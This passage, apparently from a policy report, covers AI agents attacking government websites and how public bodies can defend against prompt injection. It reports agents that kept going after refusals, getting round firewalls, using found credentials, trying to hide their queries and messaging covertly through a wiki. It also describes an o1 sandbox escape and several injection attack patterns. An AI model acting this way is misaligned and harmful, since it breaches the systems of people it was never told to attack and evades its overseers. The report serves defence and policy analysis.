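Several things remain unclear. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia did not notice the break-in on its own, and that the government's investigation is meant to find out why. The list of what the model touched comes from OpenAI's own review. Nobody can tell from the email whether someone else had used the same flaw earlier. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected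 site.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the agents' dealings with three other Australian bodies, including AIHW, as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, found that OpenAI's agents had probed AIHW's site for weaknesses on 20 and 21 June. After a firewall blocked them, they fetched the file from a server AIHW used for testing new pages. The file was public, so Marles was right about the data, but trying to break into a website is not normal use.

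This was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website without anyone telling it to attack. News reports called it the first known case overall, but people had already used AI agents to break into Mexican government systems six months earlier.

### Failed attempts in the United States and Canada

Transluce found other attempts in public records from urlquery.net, a free service that opens web addresses and reports what it finds. Agents had sent tens of thousands of queries through it, apparently to get around restrictions on their own access. The service's reports are public unless a user with an account makes them private.

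On 17 June, the day before the Medicare break-in, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*. Transluce thinks they were working on a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google test of research skills, about school counsellors and race-related bullying. When ordinary requests failed, an agent tried SQL injection, which also failed. The department later confirmed that the activity had no impact.

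Library and Archives Canada received 899 queries on 28 May and 9 June, apparently from an agent looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) reports that 13 of them contained attacks. The attacks failed, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security saw no sign of a breach.

Transluce noticed similarities with activity that OpenAI admitted, but does not confidently attribute the Canadian attempt to the company. The Education Department case is also unsettled. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used other American government sites in unexpected ways. In one case they used login details they found online to get data from the Census Bureau, according to Big Technology's *Here's Everything OpenAI's Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking*.

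Transluce found no case in its records where agents had obtained non-public information. This is limited reassurance, because the Medicare break-in was real and Transluce's main source covers only what agents did in public view. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that agents created a disposable email address on 14 June and tried to register a urlquery.net account, which would have let them hide later queries.

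Public bodies may be unusually exposed to this kind of behaviour. Developers like to test research agents on obscure facts that have one correct answer, and governments publish many of these, often on old websites. Even a failed attempt can burden the site. If the 200,000 requests had been spread evenly over the day, the department's site would have had to answer more than two a second.

### Why an agent continues after a refusal

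Developers often train agents by scoring their results. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, anything else scores 0, and a website refuses the agent's request. If the agent stops, it scores 0, but if it tries a workaround with even a 2% chance of success, it scores 0.02 on average. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so over many rounds the agent learns to keep trying.

The developer can add a penalty. If the scoring system notices a forbidden attempt with probability d and deducts k points, the average score becomes

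q − dk

If an attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding (q) and a 10% chance of being caught (d), and the penalty is as large as the reward (k = 1), the average score for trying is −0.08, so the agent does better by stopping. But if the scoring system catches only one attempt in a hundred, the average is +0.01 and the agent again does better by trying. A rule that the developer can't check reliably may therefore have little effect on what the agent learns.

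An error from a website is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the site is overloaded, that the address has changed, or that the owner doesn't want the visitor there. A useful agent has to work around the first two. In the earliest clear case that Transluce found, from March 2026, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the page directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put its own program into a web address. Each step went only a little further than the one before, so there was no obvious point where persistence became an attack.

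This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because outsiders can't inspect how OpenAI trained the model. The behaviour may also be very rare. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and if one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would still produce ten.

Researchers had predicted the general pattern long before. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a system with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself from interference unless its designers prevented this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, warned in 2016 that a system would do damage if its objective left out things its designers cared about.

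OpenAI itself published a much closer precedent in September 2024. It had given its o1 model a hacking exercise, but the computer the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model scanned the test network, found a badly configured management tool, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. OpenAI considered this harmless in context, though it recognised the link to the older predictions. The Medicare case came 21 months later and had a real victim, a government. That agent had been asked to find statistics, whereas o1 had been asked to hack something.

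### Attackers who direct the agents

People can also deliberately use an agent to attack a government. Anthropic described an early case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, using its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including government agencies. The group had evaded the model's safeguards. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the technical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to test its account.

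The Mexican campaign did far more damage to public bodies. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that an unknown attacker used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to target nine federal, state and municipal agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The victims included the federal tax authority and the National Electoral Institute. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* reports that hundreds of millions of citizen records were stolen. Mexico has about 130 million people, so many of them must appear in more than one record.

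The campaign's targets included the public water and drainage service for the Monterrey area. Gambit Security, which uncovered the campaign, asked the industrial security company Dragos to examine the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered files, mostly attack scripts that AI had written. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office systems with the industrial ones and identified it as an important target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

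The break-in to the utility's office network is therefore a case of exploitation in the wild, while the attempt on its operational technology failed. Dragos found no new industrial techniques, and this finding is persuasive because the company could profit from alarm. Its advice that operators need better monitoring of industrial networks is also sensible, though Dragos sells such monitoring. The attacker also needed to know very little, which is more worrying. In the past, an intruder in a water company's office network might not have recognised that server.

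### The DeepSeek intruder

Unit 42 could study the intruder who tried and failed to exploit Langflow with DeepSeek because the intruder's own agent had exposed the operation. When the agent started a file server, it shared the whole working folder with the internet, including target lists, access keys and records of its sessions.

The intruder, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, used the messaging service Telegram to send tasks to an agent built on DeepSeek and an open-source program called Hermes Agent. In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow and found 84 servers. One was vulnerable, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten other types of product and chose n8n, which automates office workflows. A search service listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable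 versions. The exploit needed a publicly accessible form, which none of the three had. A scan of more than 50 others also found nothing usable. Unit 42 recovered no human instructions after the first.

The figure of more than 460 targets covers both the agent's attacks and those the intruder ran by hand, which account for all the confirmed successes. Unit 42 lists data stolen from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment, and commands run on 11 systems with the programming tool Marimo. That would be 14 successes, or 3% of the targets, but the report also refers to only three. The Hacker News pointed out the discrepancy in *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) and asked for an explanation. The intruder attacked a Malaysian government body by hand over several days, much more carefully than the agent had attacked its targets.

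Unit 42 writes that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. That estimate seems high for checking the versions of about 40 servers, which a short script could also do. The agent's ability to drop a failed plan and choose another is better evidence of progress. Unit 42 concludes that the attack narrowly failed, and that servers with weaker settings would have been open to it.

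### Speed and sophistication

Kate of the NCSC told Powell that AI was mainly making attacks faster and more numerous, and that the agency had not seen a material rise in their sophistication. Some AI-written attacks were easier to spot, because the people behind them lacked the expertise to notice mistakes. The Mexican and DeepSeek cases fit this view. In Monterrey, Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program with 49 modules and improved it during the intrusion, but built it from methods that anyone could look up. Dragos estimates that the work took hours, when it used to take days or weeks.

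Speed alone can still change who gets attacked. Suppose breaking into a small council takes one skilled person two weeks at £1,000 a working day, so each attempt costs £10,000. If one attempt in ten succeeds and a success is worth £20,000, the earlier profit formula shows an average loss of £8,000 per attempt, because the average attempt brings in only £2,000. An agent that does the same work with the same technique for £200 would make an average profit of £1,800, which makes the council worth attacking.

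The evidence from later in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the NCSC's view. The DeepSeek agent did not break into anything in May, but in November Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described attackers who had used Cairn, an open-source agent framework, to breach organisations in these sectors autonomously. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which agents each worked on a different layer of a company's defences and together did what would normally take several teams about two weeks. The AI Incident Database lists a report that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to compromise Taiwanese government systems.

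AI agents still mainly make break-ins faster. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracked several campaigns in which agents automated break-ins across different platforms, using standard tools and leaving distinctive traces. The best counterexample is the attack on MONAI Label, the medical-imaging software, in which the attackers' agents found a flaw that its developers did not know about. Finding new flaws used to be a mark of a skilled attacker. One such case doesn't overturn the NCSC's judgement, but public bodies should not assume that AI attackers will use only known flaws.

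### Whether these are AI vulnerabilities

DSIT's test is whether a flaw would persist without the AI. The hole in the Medicare portal and the weak points in the Mexican networks would both have persisted. On the victims' side, these were ordinary software and password problems with standard fixes.

It is less clear whether the models had vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is usually a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner did not intend. Claude's safeguards had one, because attackers got Claude to do work that Anthropic forbids. The Medicare agent did something OpenAI did not intend, but no attacker was involved, so "safety failure" describes it better. The term "vulnerability" hardly fits DeepSeek either, since the intruder had chosen a model with few safeguards to evade. OpenAI's systems had refused some of the same intruder's requests, and OpenAI disabled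 an account it believes was linked to the campaign. That may have slowed the intruder, but other models were available.

The label affects who can fix the problem. An agent's tendency to persist has no CVE number, and Services Australia could not have installed an update for it. Whoever runs an agent sets the limits on its permissions, so a public body has to rely on that operator and can only make its own systems harder to enter.

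### The duty to tell victims

Existing rules on reporting breaches mostly apply to the organisation that was breached. Australia's data breach scheme requires an organisation to report the loss of personal information it holds if serious harm is likely. Services Australia apparently lost no personal information, and the scheme does not require the party that broke in to report anything. California's 2025 law on advanced AI does require developers to report certain incidents, but to a state office rather than to the victim. Under that law, a loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured.

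OpenAI therefore seems to have had no specific legal duty to tell Services Australia about the break-in. But Australian law prohibits computer intrusion. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that a government task force is considering whether anyone committed an offence. Such offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, a test that is hard to apply when no employee chose the target.

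With no rule to follow, OpenAI did what security researchers customarily do when they find a flaw, and wrote to the address set aside for such reports. But researchers normally report a flaw without having used it to look around the system. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but it was headed "security vulnerability", and staff put it through the routine checks for a tip from the public. A phone call telling the national cyber agency that an intruder had been inside a government server would probably have got a faster response.

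OpenAI also kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a wiki to exchange messages, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June* describes repeated late disclosures, some because the company had not noticed the activity and others because it chose not to reveal it. By contrast, according to Anthropic's report on the 2025 spying campaign, the company investigated for ten days, during which it closed accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic had the easier task, because it caught the campaign under way and someone else was mostly to blame.

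OpenAI has since apologised to Australia, promised a task force there, and notified dozens of other organisations its models may have affected. The Australian government has signalled that its planned AI standards may require companies to report such break-ins. A reporting deadline that started when OpenAI found the break-in could have removed most of the 30 days it waited, but not the 54 days before that, when neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the agency's had detected it.

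## Designing systems for a model that can be deceived

Services Australia learned of its break-in 85 days late, and a council might never find out that its AI assistant had followed instructions planted in an email. It is safer to treat an LLM as what David C calls an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit what it can do once someone has deceived it. He wants developers to rely mainly on ordinary software outside the model that blocks forbidden actions, whatever text the model has processed.

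### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. A company let customers use a compiler that had permission to write to a protected folder, which held the compiler's usage statistics and the company's billing records. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. When one of them entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the system checked only the compiler's permissions.

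Programmers can fix this by passing the customer's permission along with the file name, so that the computer checks the customer's rights instead of the compiler's. LLMs have no equivalent fix, because nobody can reliably tell whose words caused an action.

The same problem appears in a hypothetical example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its normal work, which delays detection.

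### Why a filter is not enough

Many suppliers offer filters that look for planted instructions before the model reads them. An attacker can defeat a filter that stops 99% of attempts by trying repeatedly, and the same is true of a model that ignores 99% of planted instructions. With 500 independent attempts, the attacker has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not fully independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, working as a coding agent. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so some targets apparently resist however often the attacker tries. Assuming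 independence therefore overstates the danger of repeated attempts, but 63% is still far too high for an assistant that can open confidential files.

Researchers who let attackers study a defence and adapt to it have defeated most published filters.

A filter can also block innocent messages. A resident who writes "please ignore my previous email" uses almost the same words as a typical attack. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a set of harmless prompts containing such words, which researchers use to measure how often a filter wrongly blocks them.

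Some newer filters stop most attacks and raise few false alarms. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight models in 215 scenarios involving business software. In one, a user asks an agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account owner, but an attacker has planted a line in the record saying that summaries now go to a "compliance" address, which belongs to the attacker. Without a filter, such attacks succeeded in 32% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the model. These are upper bounds, because the researchers used one of the models to select the scenarios. Their own filter cut the success rate by 75 to 77 percentage points on the three models they tried it on, and raised no false alarms on real harmless content.

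Dingeto and Leeney work for StackOne, which sells software for connecting agents to business systems. They chose a small filter partly because the attacks shared surface features, such as audit labels and official-looking addresses. An attacker who knew that could leave those features out. The filter would still be useful for stopping low-effort, copied attacks, but a council shouldn't give an assistant more access because the filter is in place.

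### Lowering the assistant's privileges

Suppose a council's AI assistant reads residents' emails, drafts replies and can open any housing case file. An attacker emails about a broken boiler and adds a hidden line telling the assistant to include in its reply the new address of a named tenant, who has moved to escape a violent partner. If the assistant can open case files while it handles that email, the address stays private only if the model doesn't follow the hidden instruction.

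An LLM should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A member of the public can't open case files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to open them while handling an email from the public. Ordinary software enforces this by withdrawing the case-file tool as soon as the email enters the prompt. If the prompt contains text from several people, the assistant is limited to the privileges of the least trusted person. The limit also has to apply to any notes the assistant saves, because an instruction hidden in the email could otherwise resurface a week later in a task with full access.

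Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to Biba's integrity model from the 1970s, in which a program that reads untrusted data loses the right to authorise important actions. The research system FIDES applies this idea to AI agents by labelling each piece of data by how trustworthy and how secret it is, then checking the labels before the agent acts.

Labels help only if they are right. When an officer pastes a resident's email into the chat window, a stranger's text looks like the officer's own instruction. Narisetty and colleagues also point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. A public body should insist that unlabelled data be treated as untrusted by default.

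The rule makes the assistant much less useful in this example, because it can no longer look up the repair date that the resident asked about. The council could restore some of that usefulness by having residents send messages through an account they log in to. The assistant could then be given the resident's own access, so it could open only that resident's case. An email address is too easy to forge to serve the same purpose.

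### Separating the planner from the reader

Another solution is to use two models, one that plans the work and never sees untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison proposed this in 2023, and Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich developed it into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

If the officer asks the assistant to reply to an email with the date of the tenant's next repair visit, such a system could work as follows.

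1. The planner sees only the officer's request. It writes a short program: read the email, find the case reference, open the case, get the date and draft a reply.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gives the email to the reader, which returns a case reference. The planner refers to this answer by a name such as "reference 1" and never sees its contents.
3. The software has recorded that the reference came from an outside email. Before opening the case, it checks a rule that the council has set, for example that the case must belong to the sender and that the council has verified the sender's identity.
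4. The software copies the date into a draft and addresses it to the tenant's contact details in the council's records.

The hidden line about the other tenant reaches only the reader, which can't open files or send anything. It could still make the reader return the wrong case reference. A fixed plan alone would not prevent that, but the rule in step 3 does, because CaMeL tracks where each value came from and who may receive it.

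This protection depends on someone writing good rules. For each tool, a council would need to decide which data may go to whom, and a rule that is too loose would let the attacker's reference through.

The wording of the reply is a further weakness. If the officer wants a warmer letter, the software might give one model both the email and the case notes. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that a planted instruction could then make the model hide confidential details in the draft, using characters that don't appear on screen. The council could avoid this by inserting the date into a standard letter, but the reply would be less personal.

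Debenedetti's team also showed that information can leak from CaMeL indirectly. For example, if a program loads an outside web page only when a case is marked urgent, the owner of that page can work out which cases are urgent without seeing any file.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Debenedetti and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action. The table applies them to the council's assistant.

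| Pattern | How it would work | What the council loses or still risks |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model matches a request to a fixed list, such as "send the repairs form", and never sees the result | It can't handle requests that the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads the email | An attacker can't add an action but can still alter the text of a reply |
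| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and may return only "urgent" or "not urgent" | An attacker can get their own email into the wrong pile |
| Dual LLM | The planner never sees the email, and the reader has no tools | The reader can still return false or misleading text |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | It needs more computing and carefully written rules |
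| Context-minimisation | The software turns the resident's question into a database search, then deletes the question before the model writes an answer | The answer can't take account of the resident's own words |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little from planning in advance, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what the emails contain. That is true when an officer makes a precise request, but it is less convincing for a council, where an officer may ask the assistant to "deal with today's emails" and the real requests are in the emails themselves. The council could combine patterns by having a reader sort each email into a category, such as repairs, rent or change of address, with a fixed plan for each. At that stage, an attacker could at worst trigger the wrong plan. Officers would handle anything unusual.

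The group doubts that general-purpose agents can offer reliable protection while they depend on the current class of language models. If it is right, a council would be safer with several narrow assistants than with one that can do everything.

### How well these designs work

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, some with planted instructions. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It also processed about 2.8 times as much text as the undefended agent, which would raise the cost of each task by a similar factor.

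Other designs make different compromises. Progent checks every tool call against rules that limit the agent to what the task needs. It can be added to an existing agent without rebuilding it, and its developers reported that it reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1%. Task Shield checks whether each action serves the user's goal. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that with Task Shield, 2.07% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 69.79% of tasks. These tests used different models, so the figures can't reliably rank the designs.

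These tests also share a weakness, because their attacks came from a fixed list. Filters had performed very well against such lists until attackers adapted to the filters. Narisetty and colleagues therefore retested Progent with an attack written specifically to get past it. Progent had cut the average success rate of the original attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the new attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they used one small model and a single handwritten attack template. They expect fixed rules to be harder to defeat than a filter, since the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow. However, nobody has yet tested these systems as thoroughly as the filters.

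Low attack success rates can also mislead when the test setup makes the attacker's goal impossible. An agent with no tool for sending email will never leak a file by email, however easy it is to deceive. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites a replication study's recommendation that every test report whether the attacker's goal was achievable.

Most public bodies can't rebuild the assistant they buy, so the supplier usually chooses between these designs. But the public body still controls which files and tools the assistant can reach. Matsuoka ranks independent limits on an agent's powers among the most reliable controls, because they work whether the malicious instruction came from an email, a poisoned memory or the model itself.

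### When human approval becomes a formality

The council could require an officer to approve every case file the assistant opens and every reply it sends. In principle this would stop the attack on the tenant's address. But suppose an officer approves 200 actions a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. The officer will see a malicious request about once every 50 working days, and by then will have learned to expect that every request is safe to approve. At ten seconds each, the approvals also take more than half an hour a day, so the officer will be under pressure to go faster.

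Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers can approve unsafe actions. Even a careful officer can't see characters that the screen doesn't display. The group also advises against exempting messages to colleagues as harmless, because an attacker could use one to ask another officer to ignore a security alert.

Approval works better when requests are rare and informative. The joint guidance reserves it for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as deleting important records, and recommends that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions qualify. The council's requests could show the recipient, the files the assistant had used and whether any part of the instruction came from an outside email. Managers could also insert a few obviously wrong requests each month and count how many the officers approve. If the officers approve most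 of these, the council shouldn't count approval as a safeguard.

A user's approval of a tool can also go out of date, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to tools, lets an approved tool change what it does without asking the user again. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a tool was connected to the same agent as a user's WhatsApp account. The tool presented a harmless instruction when the user installed it, then switched to a malicious one after its second use and got the agent to expose the user's messages.

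### Logs and a way to work without the assistant

If the assistant leaks an address, the council has to find out how. An ordinary log might show only that the assistant opened a case file, which it does hundreds of times a day. A useful log would also record which officer made the request, which email was in the prompt and where each value came from. The NSA found that many MCP products keep only minimal records or none. It recommends logging every use of a tool, with the exact inputs and the identities involved.

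The agent must not be able to change those records. In another of the joint guidance's invented examples, someone asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and having a person review any request before a log is deleted. They also admit that agents produce huge, repetitive logs that are hard to search, so a council would need to decide in advance what to look for.

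Once the council finds a problem, it may have to switch the assistant off. Restoring an earlier version isn't always enough. Matsuoka points out that a backup can contain the same poisoned memory as the live system, and that an agent with access to the backups could damage them too. The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that operators keep a version they know is good.

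People also need to be able to do the work without the assistant. Suppose four officers answer 400 emails a day with it, and each could answer 40 without it. If the assistant is off for five working days, they will answer 160 a day and fall behind by 1,200 emails. The council probably can't keep six spare officers to cover the shortfall, but it can decide beforehand how to find the urgent emails, such as those from people about to lose their homes, and practise doing so. Under the guidance for industrial control systems, operators should prepare for manual working in a similar way.

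### What the official rules require

Three recent documents cover much of this subject: the joint guidance on agents, the NSA's information sheet on MCP, and ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard also known as EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard partly to earlier guidelines from the NCSC and CISA.

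| | ETSI EN 304 223 | Joint guidance on agents | NSA sheet on MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Adopted 8 December 2025 | 1 May 2026 | 20 May 2026 |
| Main audience | Developers and operators of AI systems, and those who control their data | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | US national security systems, the defence department and its suppliers |
| Permissions | Only what the system needs to function, after a risk assessment | The minimum for the task, and never broad access to sensitive data | Block each tool from files and networks it doesn't need |
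| Human control | Operators should be able to oversee the system | A person approves high-impact actions | Warns that approvals are often weak or out of date |
| Logs | Operators shall log system and user actions | Detailed logs that agents can't alter | Log every use of a tool and connect the logs to existing security monitoring |
| Recovery | Tested plans for incidents and recovery | Safe defaults and a return to a known good version | An inventory of tools and versions, to speed up repairs |

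The joint guidance is the strictest about where to use agents, advising organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Housing case files are sensitive, so on a strict reading the council shouldn't let an agent open them, however well the supplier has designed it. But the guidance also recommends giving agents more access and independence in stages, which suggests the limit may not be permanent. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised starting with lower-risk uses before expanding.

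None of the three documents is binding on public bodies by itself. The ETSI standard has the firmest wording, but its "shall" covers only what an organisation must do to meet the standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards, but this duty doesn't apply to councils or hospitals. Estonia's entry for the standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation behind it. CISA (2026) describes the joint guidance as recommendations, and the NSA sheet is also advice. By contrast, CISA's patch deadlines are compulsory for civilian federal agencies.

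Voluntary standards can become law. An earlier ETSI standard for internet-connected consumer devices became the basis of compulsory rules in Australia in March 2026, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), expects growing pressure to comply with rules on agents and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduce the risks. Data protection law in the UK and the European Union already requires security appropriate to the risk. A council that ignored all this advice could struggle to defend itself after a leak.

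There is little evidence on whether public bodies comply. A brief search in early December 2026 found no published assessment of a public body against any of the three documents. The Irish and SolarWinds surveys are not encouraging, since they found little monitoring specific to AI and weak enforcement of AI rules in state and local government.

A public body can bind its supplier to parts of the standard by writing them into the contract. For the council's assistant, the most useful clauses would probably require the supplier to keep outside emails from reaching the case-file tool, give the council full logs, and announce model changes in advance.
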